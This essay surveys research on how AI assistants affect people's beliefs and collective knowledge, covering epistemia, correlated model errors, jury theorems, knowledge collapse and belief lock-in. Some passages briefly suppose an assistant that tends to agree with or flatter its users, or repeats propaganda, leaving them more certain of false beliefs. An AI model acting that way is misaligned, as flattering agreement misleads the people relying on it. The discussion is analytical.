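Quattrociocchi and colleagues use the word *epistemia* for a condition in which people accept a text because it is plausible, without checking whether it is true. It produces "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment". They contrast assistants with search engines, which return a list of documents and leave the user to compare them. An assistant searches, selects and explains in one step, and its single answer can hide disagreement among the sources. They see a danger even in a system that works well, because it makes judging for oneself optional.

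One objection is that judging for oneself has always been optional. Someone who looks up St John's wort in an encyclopaedia also gets one clear answer and doesn't evaluate it. Hardwig argued that believing experts this way is often the most rational thing a layperson can do. Search engines didn't force anyone to compare documents either, and a person who opened only the top result judged very little.

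Quattrociocchi and colleagues could reply that editors and experts judged the encyclopaedia's claims for its reader, whereas nobody may have judged the assistant's claims for its user. That is true when the assistant guesses but not when it restates the official leaflet, so epistemia can't describe assistants' answers in general.

The Riemann proof raises a deeper difficulty for the idea. No person has judged most of its steps, yet mathematicians have about as good a reason to believe the theorem as people have to believe anything, because software reliably checked the proof. Experts still had to use their own judgment in one place, to confirm that the statement in Lean's library correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. A computer can't settle that by checking the proof, because a flawless proof of the wrong statement would also pass.

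Despite these objections, the idea is partly right, because a feeling of knowing is useful only if it is stronger when the grounds are better. When an encyclopaedia gives readers that feeling, somebody has usually done the work to support it, but an assistant's fluent answer can produce the same feeling whether the assistant found the leaflet or guessed. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiment with deliberately hard film questions, people using AI were confident but mostly wrong. The gap between confidence and accuracy is surely smaller in ordinary use.

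Assistants can also give people a false feeling of understanding. Guingrich and colleagues imagine a philosophy student who asks an assistant to explain Kant's ethics. She feels that she has understood it on her own, and her classmates think the arguments she repeats are her own. In time she loses confidence that she can construct an argument without help. The closest established finding they cite is the *Google effect*, in which people don't bother to remember information that they expect to find again with a search engine. Forgetting a date that is easy to look up does little harm, but a student who can't construct an argument may also be unable to tell when the assistant's argument is bad.

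### Being able to change one's mind

Making up one's own mind also includes being able to change it. In *AI and Epistemic Agency*, Coeckelbergh (2025) examines the control people have over forming and revising their beliefs, which philosophers call *epistemic agency*. He borrows the example of Claire, who grew up among racists and believes that white people are superior. She later learns that no scientific evidence supports this belief. She is free to give it up, but her surroundings can make that harder.

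Coeckelbergh describes several ways AI could do so. Propagandists could use it to target Claire with racist messages. Search engines and social media could show her mostly views she already holds, without anyone intending to mislead her. AI could also make statistics so available that they crowd out explanations. If Claire reads that skin colour correlates with success in her society, she may take this as support for her belief, even though the correlation doesn't show that skin colour causes success.

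In that last case, Claire's problem is that she doesn't understand why the correlation exists, though she may know that it is real. If she had learned how discrimination in schools and hiring can produce it, the statistic would have given her no reason to keep her belief.

Coeckelbergh's argument is about what could happen, and most of his examples come from social media, where users scroll through what a system selects. A conversation can have the opposite effect. In Costello, Pennycook and Rand's experiments, an assistant weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. It could respond to the evidence each person gave, which a feed of posts can't easily do. But the researchers had told it to disagree. Claire would be talking to an assistant without that instruction, and if it tended to agree with its users, she might end up more certain than before.

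## What happens when many people ask the same assistants

An assistant that agreed with Claire would mislead one person. But millions of people ask the same few assistants, so one mistake can reach all of them at once. An assistant can give each person better answers than she would have found alone and still leave the group worse at finding the truth.

### How a group can lose what its members gain

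Suppose the council in Ana's town asks 101 residents whether closing the centre to cars would cut traffic, and goes with the majority. Each resident is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. With only three residents, all three would be right 34.3% of the time and exactly two would be right 44.1% of the time, so the majority would be right 78.4% of the time. With 101 residents, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time, because at least 51 of them would rarely be wrong by chance.

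Now suppose all 101 ask one assistant, which is right 80% of the time, and repeat its answer. Each resident becomes more accurate, but they are all right or all wrong together, so the majority is right only 80% of the time.

The group suffers well before everyone defers. In the table, some residents copy the assistant and the rest still make up their own minds.

| Residents who copy the assistant | How often the average resident is right | How often the majority is right |
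|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 72% | 99% |
| 30 | 73% | 88% |
| 40 | 74% | 80% |
| 101 | 80% | 80% |

When the assistant is wrong, the 40 people who copied its answer need only 11 more mistaken people to form a majority, and typically about 18 of the other 61 residents are mistaken.

The reasoning behind the 99.9% goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. His theorem, as the encyclopedia entry *Jury Theorems* explains, concerns competent, independent people choosing between two answers by majority vote. People in real groups are rarely independent. Dietrich and List point out in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors usually all see the same evidence. If that evidence is misleading, adding more jurors won't help. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that independence and competence conflict. People often become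 competent by reading the same good sources, which makes their judgments less independent.

So the residents would probably have done worse than 99.9% without any assistant. If they had all relied on a local newspaper that was right 75% of the time, switching to the assistant would also have made the majority more likely to be right.

People can also discuss a question before they answer it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites research in which social influence made crowds more accurate, and a study in which judgments made after a minute of small-group discussion were more accurate than independent ones. In a discussion, someone who knows about the bus timetable can tell the others, but people have less to tell each other if they all arrive with the same assistant's answer.

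### Whether different assistants make different mistakes

The residents could recover some of their advantage by using different assistants, if those assistants went wrong on different questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

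Some of that agreement may come from mistakes in the tests. If a test's official answer is wrong, good models will agree on the right one, and the researchers will count this as a shared mistake. This is unlikely to explain most of the agreement, because weaker models also agreed more than chance would predict.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a user couldn't have told which.

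Shared mistakes make a second opinion less useful. Suppose two assistants are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so an answer they agreed on would be right 94% of the time. If the second assistant always matched the first on half the questions and was independent on the rest, they would both be right on 72% and both wrong on 12%, so an answer they agreed on would be right only 86% of the time.

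Independent advisers often disagree, even when each is usually right. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate that if someone asked 20 independent advisers, each right 90% of the time, the majority would almost never be wrong, but at least two advisers would take each side in about 61% of cases. If a panel hardly ever splits, the questions may be easy, or its members may be making the same mistakes. Users still seem to find unanimity reassuring. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people relied more on a panel of three AI systems when all three agreed, and a single dissenting system partly relieved the pressure to conform.

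*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested whether shared AI errors have already spread to people. It first compared three older models on 568 questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in other research. This measure exaggerates how alike the models are, because errors also correlate when the same events surprise different forecasters. For example, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

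Spiro then looked at 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but no more than one would expect from people learning the truth as events unfolded. The test was weak because it had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, it measured the change soon after ChatGPT appeared, and Metaculus forecasters were far more accurate than the models and had little reason to copy them.

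### Similar answers to open questions

Similarity between assistants' answers matters more when a question has many good answers than when it has only one, such as the capital of France. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and scored how close the answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical text. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

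*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these scores mean little without a better comparison. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will look alike even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas also scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed that mark two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains. When they repeated the test with 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river, but others compared it to a pickpocket, a glacier or a calligrapher. Changing the prompt reliably produced more variety.

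Neither study collected answers from people. Kim and colleagues cite one that did, by Wenger and Kenett. In that study, models' answers to creative tasks were much more alike than people's answers were.

For beliefs, the closest equivalent to a metaphor is the choice of what to mention. Ana's neighbours might each ask an assistant what to consider before voting on the town centre. If every assistant lists traffic, air quality and shop takings, few voters may think about how a disabled neighbour would reach the chemist, even if every fact listed is true. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) calls this an agenda-setting function, because the facts that are easy to find influence which issues people care about.

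### How shared knowledge could run down

*Narrowing the Horizon* also quotes the economist Peterson's definition of *knowledge collapse*, a progressive narrowing of the information available to people. This differs from *model collapse*, in which models trained on their own output gradually lose the rarer parts of what they had learned. People can narrow the available information even if they write every word themselves. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a journalist who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes an article about its list. Software that detects AI-written text would not flag the article, and the next assistant to search the web would find ChatGPT's choices credited to the journalist. Journalists who all used Google's top results had a similar effect, though they took longer to write such articles.

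*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a more detailed model. It distinguishes general knowledge, such as how the liver breaks down medicines, from knowledge of a particular case, such as which medicines Ana is taking. Good decisions need both. A programmer who tracks down a rare fault fixes her own system and also learns something that would help others if she wrote it up. But she gets almost no reward for helping them, so she considers only her own benefit when deciding how hard to work.

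An AI system that diagnoses her particular fault gives her less reason to investigate. She is better off today, but she adds less to what everybody knows. Meanwhile the world changes and old knowledge goes out of date. The model describes the stock of general knowledge by its precision, *X*, which is higher when people's best estimate is closer to the truth. In the next period, the precision is

*X*′ = 1 / (Σ² + 1 / (*X* + *E*))

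where *E* is what people's effort adds and Σ² measures how much the world has changed. Suppose *X* is 10, *E* is 10 and Σ² is 0.05. Effort raises the precision to 20, change brings it back to 10, and the stock holds steady. If AI halves the effort, so that *E* is 5, the stock falls to 8.6 in the next period and eventually settles at about 7.8.

It settles there only if effort stays at 5. In the model, general knowledge also makes effort worthwhile, so people make even less effort as the stock shrinks. The outcome depends on how sharply they respond to a change in the reward for effort, which economists call the *elasticity* of effort. At an elasticity of 4, a 10% fall in the reward cuts effort by about a third. Below 4, the stock always settles at some positive level, though a lower one when AI is more accurate. Above 4, the stock keeps falling towards zero once it drops past a tipping point,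 and if the AI is accurate enough, it falls towards zero from any starting level.

People's welfare can therefore rise and later fall as AI becomes more accurate. Better sharing of what people have learned always raises welfare. According to the MIT Stone Center's summary, the best policy in the model is a moratorium on this kind of AI while the stock recovers, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy.

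That would be a drastic step on present evidence. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that nobody has measured the elasticity that collapse depends on. They add that people may spend the effort they save on harder problems, which could increase public knowledge. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, points out that each generation in the model is identical and leaves before the next arrives, so the model has no older people to pass on what they know.

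The model also assumes that advice about a particular case is worthless without general knowledge. This seems right for a doctor, but Ana can follow a correct warning about her pill without knowing any pharmacology. Finally, the basic version assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, but as Acemoglu and colleagues note, AI has already helped scientists design new proteins. When the model is extended to let AI produce some new knowledge, the stock of general knowledge no longer falls to zero, though it can still fall a long way. If AI could fully replace human effort in producing knowledge, their argument wouldn't apply.

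### Pressure on the sources assistants draw on

Some of the effort in the model leaves a public record. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Kallel and El Louadi take the figure from del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who compared the site with similar platforms and with regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where people read and wrote less on subjects that ChatGPT covers well.

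These declines fit the model, but they don't measure how much knowledge was lost. If the missing questions duplicated ones already answered on the site, little was lost. Programmers may also be solving new problems in private chats, where other people can't see the solutions but the AI company may be able to learn from them.

News publishers depend on visits for advertising and subscriptions, so they may lose income when Google's overviews reduce clicks on ordinary results. If they then employ fewer reporters, assistants will have less to draw on when someone asks about a local election, a subject that already has few sources.

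arXiv, a free server where researchers post papers before journals review them, has too much material instead of too little. In October 2026 it limited each submitter to two papers a month, after monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years. AI has made papers much quicker to write, but moderators still have to look at them. A cap protects their time, though it delays a careful researcher's third paper as readily as a careless one's. News is changing in a similar way, since Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote some or all of about 9% of recent US news articles.

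### When assistants learn from the people they advise

Developers train new models partly on what people write and prefer, which earlier models may have influenced. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes how this loop could entrench a false belief. In the paper's model, many people each make rough measurements of some quantity and report their beliefs to one AI, which combines them and announces the result. Each person then treats the announcement as independent evidence, although it already includes their own belief.

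Suppose 100 people each have evidence with a weight of 1. The AI counts each person's report at a fifth of its weight, so their combined evidence has a weight of 20 in its announcement. Each person also counts the announcement at a fifth, so the evidence comes back to her with a weight of 4. After the second and third round trips, the same evidence has a weight of 16 and then 64. It eventually far outweighs new measurements, and any errors in the early ones become permanent. If people and the AI each counted the other at a twentieth, the weight would come back as 0.25 and soon fade.

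In general, the group gets stuck on a false value if

*n* × *a* × *b* > 1

where *n* is the number of people, *a* is the AI's trust in each of them and *b* is their trust in the AI. Otherwise, beliefs settle on the truth. For 100 people, levels of trust just above a tenth are enough to get stuck.

In the model, the AI's only evidence is what people tell it, and the people never talk to each other. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and abilities that AI systems acquire without human data would work against lock-in. The danger of lock-in therefore seems smaller for Ana's question about the herb, because hormone levels in a trial don't depend on what users believe. It seems greater for moral and political opinions, where AI systems have mostly other people's opinions to learn from.

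Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a language model played 100 people consulting an authority that summarised their own views. On all four topics, the simulated people ended up clustered near one extreme. They were told how far to trust the authority, so the simulation illustrates the mechanism more than it tests it.

Qiu and colleagues examined about 838,000 real conversations with ChatGPT models over a year and measured how varied the moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages were. The variety fell over time with GPT-4 but rose with GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at all three dates when a new model version replaced an old one. The researchers say they don't know why, and a new version may also have attracted different uses.

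How often a developer updates the model could matter too. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, analyse a similar loop and find that if the AI updates too quickly on people's beliefs, no way of weighting those beliefs reliably improves learning. Updating more slowly can help, and so can using several local systems, each trained on one community or topic. Replacing those local systems with a single global one makes people worse informed about at least one thing.

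People can also break the loop by investigating for themselves when the AI's answer fails. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues based on *Rogers' paradox*, the finding that copying others can save each person effort without making the population any better off. The paradox also held when people could copy an AI, but it disappeared when they relearned something for themselves after copying failed. To do that, they have to notice the failure, and someone who avoids a harmless herb on an assistant's advice will never notice that the advice was wrong.

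### What a shared assistant could put right

Groups also share mistakes that have nothing to do with AI. Suppose the question before the council has a tempting wrong answer, so each resident is right only 40% of the time. A majority of 101 independent residents would then be right about 2% of the time. Individuals and the majority would both do far better with an assistant that is right 80% of the time. Independence helped the residents in the earlier example, but when a misconception is popular, it makes a wrong majority more likely.

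A common source can also give people on opposite sides the same facts to argue from. If Ana and her neighbour both accept the same traffic forecast, they can debate how much quiet streets are worth instead of debating the forecast. A shared mistake is also easier to fix than many separate ones, because a developer who corrects the assistant corrects it for everyone who asks afterwards. But people who have already read the old answer will keep their false belief unless something prompts them to ask again.

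Marchal and colleagues suggest using AI systems to check facts at scale, for instance by gathering evidence and tracing where an image first appeared. The experiments on conspiracy theories show that an AI's rebuttal can change minds in conversation. Checking every post on a social network is harder, because most posts aren't false. Suppose 50,000 of a million posts are false, and a checker flags 90% of the false ones and 5% of the true ones. It would flag 45,000 false posts and 47,500 true ones, so just over half of its warnings would be wrong. If several networks used the same checker, they would all wrongly flag the same true posts.

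Automated checkers also need someone to have found out the truth first. In the research by Wack and colleagues mentioned earlier, models did better on false stories that a professional fact-checker had already covered. If a network dismissed its human fact-checkers because AI did so well, the AI might then do worse.

Early choices of assistant could matter a good deal, since both good and bad effects can compound. Someone with a reliable assistant can use it to compare new assistants and pick a better one, while someone whose assistant flatters them or repeats propaganda will find that choice harder and may not see any need to make it.

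### Proposals for keeping errors correctable

Marchal and colleagues warn that badly aligned AI systems could cause *epistemic drift*, which seems to mean a gradual move away from the standards people use to judge knowledge. In one of their scenarios, an AI system collecting opinions about the stock market picks up a fictional story about a company's collapse and reports it as news. Other systems repeat the story, and soon it appears to have many sources, even if each system cited its own source correctly. The scenario is speculative, but it requires only the copying described above.

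One of their remedies is *falsifiability*, which means that an AI system should present its claims in a form that others can prove wrong, stating its evidence, how it weighed conflicting sources, and what would make its conclusion false. Ana's assistant might add that its warning would be wrong if the official leaflet for her pill didn't list the herb. Marchal and colleagues recognise that long explanations can overwhelm people or make them trust a system too much, so a single condition Ana can test may help her more than a full record.

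They also propose that AI systems sign what they produce, so that anyone could trace a claim back through every system that handled it. In the stock-market scenario, this would show that the many reports came from one story, but not that the story was fiction. Marchal and colleagues note that such records could also help governments or companies track who wrote what.

Their other main proposal is to create *knowledge sanctuaries*, collections of scientific, historical and cultural knowledge that people have vetted and that libraries and universities protect. Qiu and colleagues' model has no source that stays the same when the AI's users change their minds, and a sanctuary would provide one. Someone would have to decide what belongs in it, and a mistake in a collection that every developer trusted would spread as widely as any other mistake.

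A protected archive would do less to counter the decline that Acemoglu and colleagues describe, because even a perfect copy of today's knowledge goes out of date. To counter that decline, people have to keep running trials, reporting on councils and writing up the faults they fix. Marchal and colleagues want public and private organisations to invest in the researchers, librarians and journalists who do this work.
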